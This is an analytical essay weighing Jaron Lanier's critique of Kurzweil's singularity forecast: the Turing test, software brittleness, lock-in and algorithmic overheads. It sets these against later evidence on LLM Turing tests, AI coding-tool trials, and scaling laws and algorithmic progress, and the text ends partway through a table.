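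Researchers could test this claim by giving two groups the same program, calling it an intelligent assistant for one group and a filter for the other, and counting the complaints. Lanier reported no such experiment, and his story about Word suggests that people complain freely about software that is supposed to be clever. Even if believing in artificial intelligence has the bad effects he described, the belief could still be true. Lanier saw this, and he presented the argument as a practical reason to disbelieve in artificial intelligence. In the earlier essay, he asked separately what would follow if computers really were conscious.

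Kurzweil replied that sceptics could always focus on what AI had not yet done. He complained that once a program achieves something, people stop calling it artificial intelligence and call it a useful technique, so the field by definition contains only unsolved problems. This is a good answer to the charge that the field had produced nothing but bad software, but it also partly supports Lanier, since it implies that the label "artificial intelligence" depends partly on people's attitudes. Lanier thought people gave machines too much credit, whereas Kurzweil thought they stopped giving machines credit once they had earned it.

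Lanier and Kurzweil also disagreed about the Loebner Prize, an annual contest in which programs tried to pass for human in conversation. Lanier called it an official Turing test and was certain that some program would win its main cash prize in the coming years. Kurzweil, a former member of the prize committee, said it was only a "narrow" Turing test because the conversations kept to particular subjects, whereas Turing had imagined unrestricted conversation. Kurzweil was right about the contest, but this does not answer Lanier, who thought it distracted from the way people lower themselves every day to suit bad software.

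### Where to draw the circle of empathy

If the Turing test cannot show whether a machine has a mind, it cannot settle how people should treat machines. Lanier discussed that question in terms of a "circle of empathy". He thought a new moral struggle was beginning over whether computers, genes or the economy should count at all, alongside biological humans, when people make decisions. He wrote that, roughly speaking, liberals want to expand the circle and conservatives want to shrink it.

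Lanier kept computers out of his own circle on faith. He reasoned that nobody can measure experience from outside, so neither side can prove its case, yet everyone has to draw the circle somewhere. He compared attempts to prove that computers could be sentient to old proofs of God's existence. He expected a new Kant to write a tedious demonstration one day that such attempts were futile, and he did not have the patience to do it himself.

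In the manifesto, Lanier doubted that Martians could tell a Macintosh from a space heater without knowing the culture that used it. *1000 Words on Why I Don't Believe in Machine Consciousness* gives a longer version of this argument. It claims that a computer sent to another planet could not determine definitively whether there were computers there, because there are theoretical limits on how fully one program can analyse another. Lanier concludes that people must be a different kind of thing, since they can recognise computers. The comparison is unfair because it holds the computer to a standard of certainty that people don't meet either. People recognise computers from familiar clues and sometimes get it wrong, and a program could use the same clues.

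Kurzweil pressed Lanier to say where the line falls by asking about neurons, which computers could already emulate. Lanier's earlier essay partly answers this. He accepted that neurons might hold the whole content of his experience, but he denied that physics picks out a brain as a single thing. Physics describes particles, and one could just as well group a brain with the noodles on its owner's plate. In his view, only experience makes the brain a unit. This explains why an accurate simulation did not impress him, but it gives no reason to think that a simulated brain would lack experience.

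Rodney Brooks was referring to this part of the essay when he called Lanier a "closet Searlean". John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room, answering Chinese messages by following a rule book. To people outside he seems to understand the messages, but he doesn't, and Searle held that a computer running a program is in the same position. Kurzweil quoted Brooks with approval and added that Lanier, like Searle, "just assumes his conclusion".

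The label fits Lanier's earlier essay, where he argued outright that computers cannot be conscious, better than it fits the manifesto. Searle thought his argument settled the matter, while Lanier said in the manifesto that nothing could settle it and presented his own view as an assumption. The more serious weakness is that Lanier described what people lose if they treat a machine that isn't conscious as a person, but did not consider what a conscious machine would lose if people treated it as a tool.

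### A machine passes

Turing predicted that by about 2000, the year of Lanier's essay, judges would identify the machine correctly no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. This was a forecast, not the criterion for passing, as *Who are you?* (2026) points out. No program passed convincingly until the 2020s. The most careful evidence is in Jones and Bergen's *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), first released as a preprint in 2025.

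The participants were 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 paid recruits from the online platform Prolific. In each game, a judge chatted simultaneously with a human and an AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes, then decided which was human. The systems were large language models, which learn to produce text from huge amounts of writing, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules. Some models received only a basic prompt with background information and an instruction to convince the judge that they were human. Others were also given a persona, which told them to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

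A system's win rate is the share of games in which the judge chose it over the real person, so 50% means judges did no better than guessing. After 1,023 games, Jones and Bergen ran 396 more with a fifteen-minute limit. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5.

| AI system | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | not tested |
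| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | not tested |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

ELIZA serves as the fixed program that Lanier's thought experiment lacked. The same groups of people who usually recognized ELIZA as a machine mistook GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games overall. A decline in human ability cannot explain that gap, because the same people judged both programs. People who used chatbots often, or knew more about them, were not consistently better or worse judges, though frequent users might be expected to do worse if talking to machines dulled people. The experiment could not detect a slow decline affecting everyone, because nobody ran the same games with people from the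 1960s.

Other results fit Lanier's argument better. Judges chose ELIZA as the human in 23% of games, about as often as GPT-4o. Some chose it because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI. Most judges made small talk, and only about 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Judges often went by writing style or gut feeling. The 300-character limit on messages also restricted what the real people could show of themselves. When judge and witness were students at the same university, and so had more in common to talk about, judges were better at finding the human, although GPT-4.5 still beat most of their fellow students.

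The effect of the persona suggests a possibility that Lanier did not consider, that a machine can lower itself to seem human. Judges were more likely to be right when they relied on a witness's lack of knowledge, because people expect an AI to know almost everything. The persona helped the models by making them sound like an ordinary, rather shy teenager. Jones and Bergen deny that this makes the result a mere trick, since a winning system has to seem more human than half of the real people it competes with. But they accept that the test may measure humanlikeness more than intelligence, and that it depends on what judges expect of people and machines.

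Judges' expectations of machines can be out of date. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a language model passed a Turing test in Finland, largely because judges did not believe that an AI could reproduce so much of the local culture. These judges underestimated the machine, whereas Lanier described people deferring to machines. Judges also make mistakes about people. *Who are you?* cites an earlier test in which judges talked to one correspondent at a time and recognised humans as human only 66% of the time.

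Gonçalves (2025, *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*) rejects the common criticism that Turing overrated human judges because people are easily fooled. He traces it largely to Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA and reinterpreted Turing's test. Lanier's complaint goes beyond gullibility. He thought people change their behaviour to suit the machine, and a short conversation with a stranger is a poor way to detect this.

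### Developers who misjudged their tools

A trial published in July 2025 by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, bears more closely on the claim that believers put up with worse software. Sixteen experienced open-source programmers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools on each task. The programmers expected the tools to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought the saving had been 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

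This is the best evidence in Lanier's favour, because skilled users thought a tool had helped them when it had not. People who think a tool is saving them time have little reason to complain about it, and Lanier thought designers needed those complaints. But METR did not compare believers with sceptics, so its trial cannot show that faith in AI caused the mistake. The programmers also kept checking the AI's work. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and reviewing and correcting code was part of what slowed them down.

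In August 2025 METR began another experiment with newer tools, and in February 2026 it reported that the slowdown had probably gone. Programmers from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit, because many programmers declined to take part or held back certain tasks to avoid having to work without AI. They may have become dependent on the tools, as Lanier feared, or they may have correctly noticed how much time the tools now saved. The missing tasks would help to decide between these explanations, so METR began redesigning the experiment.

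## Why brittle software was supposed to hold back exponential hardware

Lanier's main technical objection to the forecast concerned the fifth belief, about Moore's law. He argued that software had not improved along with hardware, and he called the state of software "the Great Shame of computer science". As processors got faster, programs seemed to get slower and more bloated, using up whatever speed and memory were available. He had hated the UNIX operating system in the 1970s, and in 2000 investors were placing their hopes in Linux, which he regarded as UNIX under another name. He admitted he was being a little unfair, since speech recognition and translation had improved and programmers had learned to run larger databases and networks.

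Lanier gave several reasons why faster chips would not provide the software that the forecast needs.

### Overheads that grow faster than the data

How long a program takes depends on how its work grows with the amount of data. A program that finds duplicates in a list by comparing every name with every other name needs about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 names and about two million for 2,000, so doubling the list quadruples the work. Computer scientists call such a method quadratic. A linear method, such as reading through the list once, does twice the work on twice the data. The work of sorting grows in proportion to n log n, where n is the number of items, so doubling the list slightly more than doubles the work.

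Faster computers help much less when a method's work grows faster than its input. On a computer a million times faster, a linear method can handle a million times as much data in the same time, but a quadratic method can handle only a thousand times as much. If each added item doubles the work, as it does when a program tries every combination, the faster computer can handle only about twenty more items. Lanier wrote that surprisingly few essential algorithms were linear, and that many problems had overheads that grew fast enough to outpace Moore's law.

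The mathematics is right, but Lanier did not show that artificial intelligence would need an algorithm whose computing demands grow steeply with the size of the problem. Kurzweil replied that the brain works in real time, although its connections are at least ten million times slower than electronic circuits. It can do this because trillions of connections work at once. So some method without prohibitive overhead must exist, at least for problems of the size that brains handle. This does not establish whether engineers could find and copy that method.

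### The laptop that needed a night

Lanier's next reason was that the parts of a computer improve at different speeds, and work piles up at any part that falls behind, like traffic on a badly designed road. He remarked that trips through Manhattan had been faster by horse a hundred years earlier.

For example, around 1990 Lanier had a program on his laptop that let him search his files by content. To answer quickly, it indexed all the files in advance, as search engines do with the web, which took about an hour. By 2000 his laptop was faster and had more capacity in every respect, but he had to leave the indexing program running overnight.

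Lanier gave no other figures, but round numbers are enough to test his explanations. At the rate he quoted for Moore's law, computers become about 100 times faster in ten years. Suppose his files also grew 100-fold, and that the old disk held around a hundred million characters. The original hour then becomes:

| How the work grows | Everything gets 100 times faster | The disk gets only 10 times faster |
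|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| n log n | about 1¼ hours | about 12½ hours |
| Quadratic | 100 hours | 1,000 hours |

Indexing belongs in the first two rows, because the program reads each file once and sorts the words it finds. If every part of the laptop had improved equally, the steeper of the two algorithms would have added a quarter of an hour to Lanier's wait, while a quadratic method would have taken more than four days. Only a slow disk explains why indexing took a night instead of an hour, and Lanier said that disks had grown in size faster than the connections to them had grown in speed. The disk bottleneck therefore explains his case better than algorithmic complexity does.

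This makes the example weaker evidence about software than he suggested. The part that fell behind was hardware, and the indexing program may have been just as good as its predecessor. A programmer could have avoided most of the wait by indexing only the files changed since the previous night. But the example does support a narrower point against Kurzweil, that a processor can improve on schedule for ten years while its owner waits longer for the same job. Kurzweil's main curve showed only calculations per second per thousand dollars.

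Lanier also complained that computers responded more slowly to a keypress than they had fifteen years earlier. Kurzweil invited him to try doing a day's work on a fifteen-year-old machine. He attributed the delays to users' requests for more sophisticated functions, and thought the delays would soon vanish if people were content with the functions they had. This is a good answer to nostalgia, because the old machines did far less, but Kurzweil also conceded that much of the extra speed went into features. Lanier would have said that users never asked for some of them, such as the guessing features in Microsoft Word.

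### Brittleness, legacy code and lock-in

Lanier emphasized software's brittleness most. A program with one wrong character may not run, whereas a bridge with one loose bolt usually stays up. In his words, software "breaks before it bends", so it needs perfection in a world where things are usually only roughly right.

Lanier's later essay *The Gory Antigora* (Cato Unbound, 2006) explains how this leads to lock-in. Programmers write new software on top of old software, and the two have to match exactly. Changing the old software may break everything built on it, so the change becomes more expensive with every program added. In *Kicking Off the Conversation* (Cato Unbound, 2006), where he answered replies to the essay, Lanier wrote that the cost of reversing a mistake "rises over time to infinity".

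He often used the computer file as an example. Until the 1980s some influential people thought files were a bad idea, because programs would store them in incompatible forms. Ted Nelson, who had the idea of linking digital documents, and Jef Raskin, who started the Macintosh project at Apple, wanted a single large field of data with no boundaries. In Edge's *The Central Metaphor of Everything?*, Lanier added that the first version of the Macintosh, which Apple never released, had no files. But UNIX, Windows and the Macintosh that Apple sold all had them, and by 2006 lecturers were teaching students about files the same way they taught them about photons. Lanier complained that nobody could now find out whether the world would be better without files.

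Brittleness also makes size itself a problem. The larger a program gets, the more old code it contains, and the more effort goes into reconciling pieces that different people wrote for different purposes. Faster processors don't reduce this effort, because people do most of the work. Lanier saw this problem in biotechnology, where each laboratory and company was building databases and models designed as if the rest of the world would conform to them. Tired researchers had to move the data between them.

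Lanier reasoned that bad software would hold back the singularity. If flesh and matter became as easy to alter as a computer's memory, the quality of the software directing the changes would set the limit. Someone could in principle program DNA to do almost anything, but designing a particular change and checking it for side effects would remain very hard. He joked that a Windows crash would probably save humanity just as the robots were about to consume it.

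His evidence for this was largely personal. He reported that in one week of January 2006, two founders of university computer science departments lost half an hour trying to read their email. Lanier also received private messages meant for someone else because of a fault in a server belonging to a famous technologist who had publicly disputed his views on software. Most people who used computers then could tell similar stories. But these breakdowns cannot show whether software was getting better or worse, since people were also using far more of it.

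### Programmers in a hurry

Lanier also blamed programmers, though he thought most of their failings were systemic. Writing code that a stranger will find easy to change in five years takes time and money, and the benefit goes to someone else. So each programmer tends to take shortcuts, which make the software more brittle. Faster processors make this worse, because companies rush out new versions of their programs to make some use of the speed, leaving programmers even less time to plan. Lanier concluded that software often becomes less efficient partly because chips improve.

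Lanier added that the same failings might appear "even if non-human agents were writing the code". This matters because believers in the forecast expected computers to take over the programming. If the short cuts come from deadlines and competition, replacing the programmers with machines won't remove the pressure. But Lanier did not consider that machines might make planning quicker and cheaper. If tidying and testing old code took almost no time or money, a company in a hurry would have less reason to skip that work.

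Lanier saw no evidence that Moore's law could outrun all these problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements". In the profile, Cave turned this into the claim that code could not keep up with processing power and never would. Lanier was more careful in the essay, where he left room for a breakthrough and denied only that faster chips would bring one about.

### Human error or something intrinsic

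Lanier asked whether software was unwieldy only because of human error or because of something intrinsic to software. He thought this was the most important question about the future of mankind if the forecasts of Kurzweil, Drexler and Moravec had any credibility. If people are the problem, better training and tools might fix it, and a clever enough machine might avoid it altogether. If the difficulty is intrinsic, a superintelligent programmer would run into it too.

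Lanier told Cave that in his twenties he believed he could cure software of brittleness, and he spent a lot of time trying. His mentor was Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. Lanier did not succeed, and the language he developed for virtual reality often crashed. His failure does not settle whether the problem can be solved, and he did not claim that it did. He said that ambitious young computer scientists ought to think they could solve it.

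Lanier offered only what he called metaphorical support for the intrinsic answer, and he joked that giving it meant briefly becoming a cybernetic totalist. If species are programs, then nature has a software crisis too. Evolution has improved its methods, for example by introducing sex, but it has always been very slow. Lanier suspected that new organisms that work take a long time to find because the number of possible organisms is vast and the connections between their parts are complicated.

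He then noticed that living things and computers both consist of layers that change at different speeds. Applications change faster than the operating system under them, and web pages change faster than browsers. Slow layers protect the space in which the fast ones can vary. But in every example he knew, a layer that changed fast could not change much. Germs develop resistance to a new drug quickly, yet they would take a very long time to evolve into owls. Programmers could quickly write a new Java applet, a small program that runs inside a web page, but it would look much like all the other applets.

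This conjecture was his answer to colleagues who imagined that a neural network running on Linux would grow until it could rewrite Linux. He thought the slow layers usually determined what a system could become. He applied the same reasoning to Bill Joy's self-replicating robots. The robots might run old software, in which case not much would happen, or they might evolve as slowly as bacteria and do little for millions of years. They could do new things soon only if people kept directing them.

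One of Lanier's own examples counts against the conjecture. He listed nature and nurture in the human mind as a slow layer and a fast one, but learning has taken people from stone tools to spacecraft while their genes have hardly changed. The Web was also a fast layer, and it grew up within a few years on top of the old operating systems he disliked. A slow layer limits the faster one above it only if it restricts what the fast layer can express, and a general-purpose computer restricts this very little. Large neural networks later ran on Linux without anyone having to rewrite it first.

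Kurzweil also disputed the claim about evolution, saying Lanier had missed the acceleration that underlies the law of accelerating returns. That reply depends on treating biology and technology as a single process. It also does not refute Lanier's point about biology, because by Kurzweil's own account even *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands of years to emerge.

### Reliable landings and cheaper dictation

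Kurzweil did not defend all software, but he denied that complex software had to be brittle. He said computers were landing a growing share of aeroplanes and monitoring patients in intensive care, with very few breakdowns. He knew of no crash that automated landing software had caused, and said that nobody could claim the same for human pilots.

These cases refute Lanier's statement that getting computers to do complex tasks reliably is "essentially impossible". But Lanier wanted software that was both reliable and easy to modify, and he accepted that engineers could approximate it "only at great expense". Landing an aeroplane is a well-defined task, and the makers of such systems can test them for years and change them rarely, which is quite different from building a program that keeps redesigning itself.

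Kurzweil's figures on speech recognition are more impressive. In 1985, he wrote, $5,000 bought a program that knew 1,000 words, needed three hours of training, was not very accurate, and could not follow continuous speech. By 2001, a $50 program knew 100,000 words, followed continuous speech after five minutes of training, and understood spoken commands for editing. Other reports from the period are consistent with these figures. Time's *Can We Talk?*, written in the mid-1980s, gave an expected price of $24,000 for the 10,000-word machine that Kurzweil was about to launch. MIT Technology Review's *Enter the Dragon* describes a continuous-speech program on sale for $99.95, although in 1995 pundits had not expected one for desktop computers before 2000.

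By Kurzweil's figures, the price of speech-recognition software per word of vocabulary fell from five dollars to a twentieth of a cent in sixteen years, a factor of 10,000. Value therefore doubled about every fourteen months, almost the pace he claimed for processors. Part of the fall must come from the size of the market, since a company that sells many copies of a program can charge little for each. Lanier had also already named speech recognition as an exception to his complaint. These programs learn to match sounds to words from recordings of people speaking, instead of following rules that programmers write by hand.

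### What Kurzweil's own rates imply

Kurzweil claimed much less for software in general. He had been writing programs for forty years, and said that his teams of three or four people now did in a few months what a dozen or more would have done in a year or more 25 years earlier. That fits his estimate that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, compared with every year for processors. Three people working for three months put in a sixteenth of the labour that twelve people put in over a year, and sixteen-fold growth in 25 years is four doublings.

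Kurzweil was right that processors and programmer productivity both improve exponentially, but by his own estimate programmers improve much more slowly. Over thirty years, doubling every six years would make programmers 32 times as productive, while doubling every year would improve processors about a billion-fold, more than 30 million times as much. A program that needed a thousand people for ten years in 2001 would still need about 300 people for a year in 2031.

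Lanier's complaint was that software lagged behind hardware, and Kurzweil had confirmed the gap. If people had to write human-level intelligence line by line, a 32-fold improvement in software would give little reason to expect it around 2030, the date Kurzweil gave for the software. His case therefore rests on the possibility that people might not have to write it, because programs could learn and models could be copied from the brain.

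### Learned software, the brain and the genome

Kurzweil worked in pattern recognition, which usually relied on what he called self-organising methods, such as neural networks, Markov models (which learn how likely one sound or word is to follow another) and genetic algorithms (programs that evolve). The designer sets up the method, but the program's detailed behaviour comes from the data, and it can do complicated things the designer did not foresee. Kurzweil argued that such systems can become more complex without becoming as brittle as programs made of explicit logical rules, though he cautioned that this approach was no easy short cut.

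This is his strongest reply, because much of what Lanier said about legacy code applies to instructions that people write and later have to reconcile. If the complexity is in what a program has learned, there are fewer instructions to reconcile. Lanier was still unimpressed in 2006. He warned readers not to believe every computer scientist who claimed to know how to get rid of brittleness, because promising partial results kept turning out to be useless.

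Kurzweil looked to the brain for the rest of the design, and thought it conservative to expect detailed models of all its regions within thirty years. He reported that the speed and resolution of brain scanning were also improving exponentially. He added that engineers did not have to imitate each neuron, since they could often replace a whole cluster with a simpler method that did the same job. His best example was Lloyd Watts's model of hearing. Used as the first stage of a speech recogniser, it could pick out one speaker against background noise, which no earlier system had managed. That is a real engineering result, but hearing is one of the brain's better understood functions, and success there is little evidence of how hard it would be to model planning or invention.

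Kurzweil argued from the size of the genome that the whole project was manageable. Human DNA holds about 800 million bytes, but much of it consists of repeats, including one sequence that occurs hundreds of thousands of times. He estimated that 23 million bytes of useful information remained, less than Microsoft Word took up. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and describing them would take roughly a million times more information than the genome holds, so the genome cannot list them. It specifies processes that wire the brain partly at random, and experience then adjusts the wiring.

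The argument shows that a short set of instructions can lead to something as complex as a brain, but such instructions can still take a very long time to find. They also need a living cell to read them, a body to grow in and years of experience. Lanier made a similar point about computers in *The Gory Antigora*, where he wrote that a program does not really exist without a machine that can run it, and that NASA could no longer read much of its own data for this reason. Someone building a brain from the genome would also have to reproduce much of what the cell does.

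### The criticism from software in *The Singularity Is Near*

Kurzweil returned to the subject in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), whose ninth chapter answers his critics. Alan's *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)* reprints much of that chapter. Three of the objections Kurzweil lists cover the same ground as Lanier's essay: what he called the criticisms from software, from failure rates and from lock-in.

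Kurzweil again granted that software progress took longer to double than hardware progress, but he now listed more kinds of it: more complex programs, more productive programmers, and more efficient algorithms for important problems. Better algorithms bear directly on Lanier's point about overheads, because they can replace a method whose overhead grows steeply with one whose overhead grows more slowly. A count of what programmers produce would miss that gain. Kurzweil also wrote that search engines, games and many other programs routinely used artificial intelligence techniques that had been research projects ten years before. He kept the plan to copy the brain, now with models of several dozen regions instead of Watts's dozen or so. He also raised his estimate of the useful information in the genome to between 30 and 100 million bytes, up to four times the old figure. The change doesn't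 affect the argument, but it shows how rough the estimate was.

The objection about failure rates came from Thomas Ray, a biologist known for evolving programs inside a computer, who thought that people were reaching the limits of conventional design. Kurzweil repeated that critical systems rarely failed, and added that any complex process, including human intelligence, has some imperfection. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands perfect software, since nobody thinks a person unintelligent for making mistakes. But Lanier wanted only programs in which a small error would cause a small failure.

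Kurzweil's answer on lock-in had changed little since 2001, when he asked why lock-in had not stopped the growth of the Internet, which depends on an enormous infrastructure. In the book he wrote that information technology had shifted rapidly in every area despite such investments. But a network can add computers without replacing its basic design, and a shared design that nobody dares to change may even help it grow. Growth is therefore no evidence against Lanier's fear that old ideas would survive inside rapidly growing systems.

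### George Dyson's praise of sloppy instructions

George Dyson agreed with Lanier that software was bad but reached the opposite conclusion. His reply on Edge, as McCarty quotes it, drew on von Neumann's last paper on the theory of computing, published in 1956. Computers of that time had parts that failed constantly. Von Neumann showed that a machine could still give reliable answers if it carried out each step many times and took the majority result. Dyson claimed that the reverse situation, bad code on reliable hardware, was equivalent.

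Von Neumann's method of majority voting doesn't quite solve the problem of faulty software. It works when the parts fail independently, so that most of them are right at any one moment. If a thousand computers run the same faulty program on the same data, they will all make the same mistake, and the majority will be wrong.

Dyson also compared the mass of obsolete routines and crashing programs to the "primordial soup" in which life began, and thought it was pushing computers towards "template-based addressing". An ordinary computer finds a piece of data by its exact numerical address, so an address that is off by one leads to the wrong data. Molecules in a cell find one another by shape, and a rough fit is often good enough. Dyson thought digital systems would come to life by adopting something similar. He praised "sloppy instructions" and thought that without bad code people would be stuck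 in a lifeless, fully programmed universe.

In *CODE*, an earlier conversation with Brockman, Dyson said that no one could have engineered anything as complicated as Windows 95 from scratch, so programmers had to build it out of independent pieces that were known to work. He called this symbiosis. Lanier described the same practice when he complained about chunks of old code from different contexts, but he took into account the difficulty of making them fit together.

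Lanier and Dyson disagree about what happens when code is slightly wrong. Evolution needs variations that survive and do something a little different. Lanier held that most errors in a program make it crash, which leaves nothing for selection to work on. Dyson's soup would then be full of variation that selection could not use. Dyson might still be right about the long run, because engineers who cannot trust their components have good reason to develop more tolerant ways of connecting them. But people would then be designing the tolerance, much as they would in Lanier's account, and the errors would only give them a reason to do it.

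### Raymond's objection that biology is brittle too

*The Gory Antigora* contrasts software with biology, describing software as the only structure of information in human experience that breaks before it bends. A small change in DNA usually has little or no effect. All people have different genes, yet few have serious birth defects. This smoothness lets evolution favor slightly better variants over slightly worse ones and improve step by step. Small changes to a program too often cause crashes that "teach observers nothing".

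Eric Raymond, a programmer and a leading advocate of open-source software, called this a howler in Cato Unbound's *Reply to Lanier*. Changing a single letter in one of the genes that lay out a fruit fly's body can have drastic effects. He wrote that DNA and digital media both use error-correcting codes, which sometimes fail, and that people don't notice how fragile biology is because most of the victims die in the womb.

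Lanier accepted that some mutations are deadly but replied that the number of embryos that fail is irrelevant. Adaptation requires only that small changes lead to small results often enough to provide a signal in the noise. He claimed that living things meet this condition and that the software of the time did not. This answers Raymond's point about biology, since evolution has plainly worked with whatever smoothness DNA provides. But Raymond's examples show that biological information can also break suddenly, which counts against the claim that software is unique. The difference is one of degree, and neither man measured it. Researchers could do so by making random changes to many programs and counting how many still worked.

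Lanier's test also helps Kurzweil's case. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers, and a slight change to one of them usually changes the output slightly or not at all. Training depends on this, since it adjusts the numbers a little at a time and keeps the adjustments that reduce the errors. By Lanier's standard, such a program has plenty of signal. It still runs on an ordinary brittle computer, but the part that has to adapt is not brittle.

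The other replies disagreed about lock-in. John Perry Barlow, a former Grateful Dead lyricist who campaigned for a free Internet, sided with Lanier in *Reply to Lanier* (Cato Unbound, 2006), which has the same title as Raymond's piece. He thought that if people's hopes for the Internet came to nothing, one reason might be the "antievolutionary nature" of current software and the monopolies that formed around it. Raymond called lock-in a myth, citing the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis. He argued that a company that has captured its whole market has to keep raising prices, and eventually its customers find it cheaper to leave. His example was TCP/IP, the open standard on which the Internet runs, which had driven out the big computer companies' private networks.

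Lanier answered that TCP/IP had not won by price alone, because the US government had helped it with a law that Al Gore sponsored. He also feared that Microsoft's code would outlive Microsoft, which is the better point. Raymond showed that customers can escape from a company, but Lanier was worried about designs, which can stay in place after their owners have gone. Linux, Raymond's own favourite, freed people from certain companies by preserving the design of UNIX. But Raymond had a good argument that lock-in is not the only explanation for files. Information has to travel between systems, and anyone who moves it will end up with a named block of data, which is a file.

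Raymond also blamed Microsoft for much of what Lanier blamed on software. He said that he had far less trouble on Linux than his neighbours had on Windows, and that Macintosh users had even less. He therefore considered good interfaces and robust programs "just engineering problems, albeit rather difficult ones", which amounts to blaming human error rather than an intrinsic flaw. Lanier replied that an Apple update had just disrupted his music software, and he guessed that repairing digital systems might take centuries. In *The Gory Antigora*, he had earlier imagined a future in which robots did nearly all the work and the very rich became a separate species. He called this scenario a farce because brittle software would slow everything down, but wrote that it would become possible, or even normal, if someone found a way to get rid of brittleness.

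## How software, and Lanier's forecasts about it, have turned out

Lanier's own remedy for brittleness was "phenotropic" software, which he explained as "the interaction of surfaces". Lanier (2003), in *Why Gordian Software Has Convinced Me*, traced the problem to the founders of computer science, who modelled information as a signal travelling down a wire. A wire carries one value at a time, so the sender and receiver have to agree in advance on a protocol, which sets what each value will mean. Lanier thought ordinary programs were full of simulated wires, and that they often fail completely when one part departs slightly from the protocol another expects.

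An eye takes in many points of light at once, and the brain uses each point to interpret the others. Software that worked like this would be "an ever better guesser instead of a perfect decoder". It would constantly make small mistakes, but it could tolerate and learn from them. Lanier and his colleagues already had face-tracking software of this kind. It broke a camera image into small patches, listed the details it found in them and compared the list with lists for known faces. This located facial features well enough to animate a three-dimensional model of the face.

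Lanier wanted whole programs to work this way. Each module would be small enough to write by ordinary methods and would connect to others by recognising their user interfaces, which people could also use. In *Jaron's World*, a later magazine column, Lanier described Embrace, an early attempt he made in 1984 with Andy Hertzfeld, who had written much of the original Macintosh operating system. Each window had a hidden digital character behind it that could learn to operate the other windows. To add two numbers, the character used an on-screen calculator, as a person would.

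*Phenotropic Programming?* (Lewis, 2018) suggests that phenotropic programming was still a set of ambitions in 2018. Since 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have released AI agents that look at a screen, move a cursor and type, much like the characters in Embrace. These agents can use programs whose makers never planned for them, but they need far more computing power than a direct connection would. A programmer foresaw this inefficiency in a comment on Slashdot's *Interview with Jaron Lanier on "Phenotropic" Development* (2003), guessing that phenotropic software might spend 99% of its effort on recognising a request and 1% on carrying it out. The programmer thought this could still make sense on a very large scale because the system would actually work.

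In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a set of exact rules for connecting language models to other software, and its main rivals adopted it. Lanier had hoped that pattern recognisers would replace protocols of this kind. Such recognisers now exist, but engineers often use these protocols to connect them to other software.

### The ten-million-line limit

Lanier made the forecast that is easiest to check in an interview for Sun Microsystems' Java website, which Slashdot's readers discussed in January 2003. He said that unless programmers found a different approach, their programs would reach a ceiling of roughly ten million lines, and that faster processors would not raise it. Workbench's *Jaron Lanier tells coders to start from scratch* gives the limit as 30 million lines.

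Whether systems of either size already existed depends on what counts as one program. In 2001 the software analyst David Wheeler counted more than 30 million lines in Red Hat Linux 7.1, an operating system together with its applications. One Slashdot reader wrote that linking two ten-million-line programs produces a program of twenty million lines. Another said that many applications already passed ten million if one included the operating system, database and graphics code underneath them, but that nobody had to think about all of it because someone else looked after each layer.

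Code bases have kept growing. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that Lanier thought was UNIX under another name, passed 40 million lines in early 2025. Google's engineers reported in 2016 that the company kept about two billion lines in a single repository. Neither figure describes a program in which every part depends closely on every other. Most of the kernel consists of drivers for particular devices, and any one computer uses only a few of them. Lanier's limit of ten million lines might hold for a program without such divisions, but he didn't define it precisely enough to test. Programmers passed that number by putting fixed interfaces between the parts, and so relied on protocols.

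### What Moore's law did for learned software

Lanier denied that Moore's law would improve the quality of software as well as its speed. He was largely right about programs that people write by hand, since a faster processor does not fix badly written code. Programs that learn from data are different, because their makers can use extra computing power to improve them through more training.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained many language models and measured each one's "loss", which is its average surprise at the next piece of text. They found that loss fell smoothly as they increased the size of the model, the amount of text and the computing power used in training. For computing power C, the relation was roughly:

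loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computing power therefore cut the loss by about 11%. If the relation held over a long enough range, the millionfold increase Lanier expected by 2030 would halve the loss. That would be a large improvement. Halving the loss reduces the number of equally likely options to its square root, so a model as uncertain as a choice among 55 words would become as uncertain as a choice among about seven.

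This contradicts Lanier's view that extra speed does not change quality, but it supports his point about overheads. Each further improvement of the same proportion requires multiplying the computing power again, and at his rate for Moore's law, halving the loss would take thirty years. Developers also need more text as well as more computing power. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that developers should increase text and model size in equal proportion, and that earlier models had received too little text for their size.

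Progress was much faster than one halving in thirty years because developers also found better algorithms and spent more money. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, has estimated each contribution. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Epoch also estimated in 2024 that computing power per dollar improved by about 30% a year and that the cost of training the largest models grew 2.4-fold a year.

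| Source of growth | Factor per year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| More computing power per dollar | 1.3 | 12% |
| Better algorithms | 2.8 | 48% |
| More spending on training | 2.4 | 40% |

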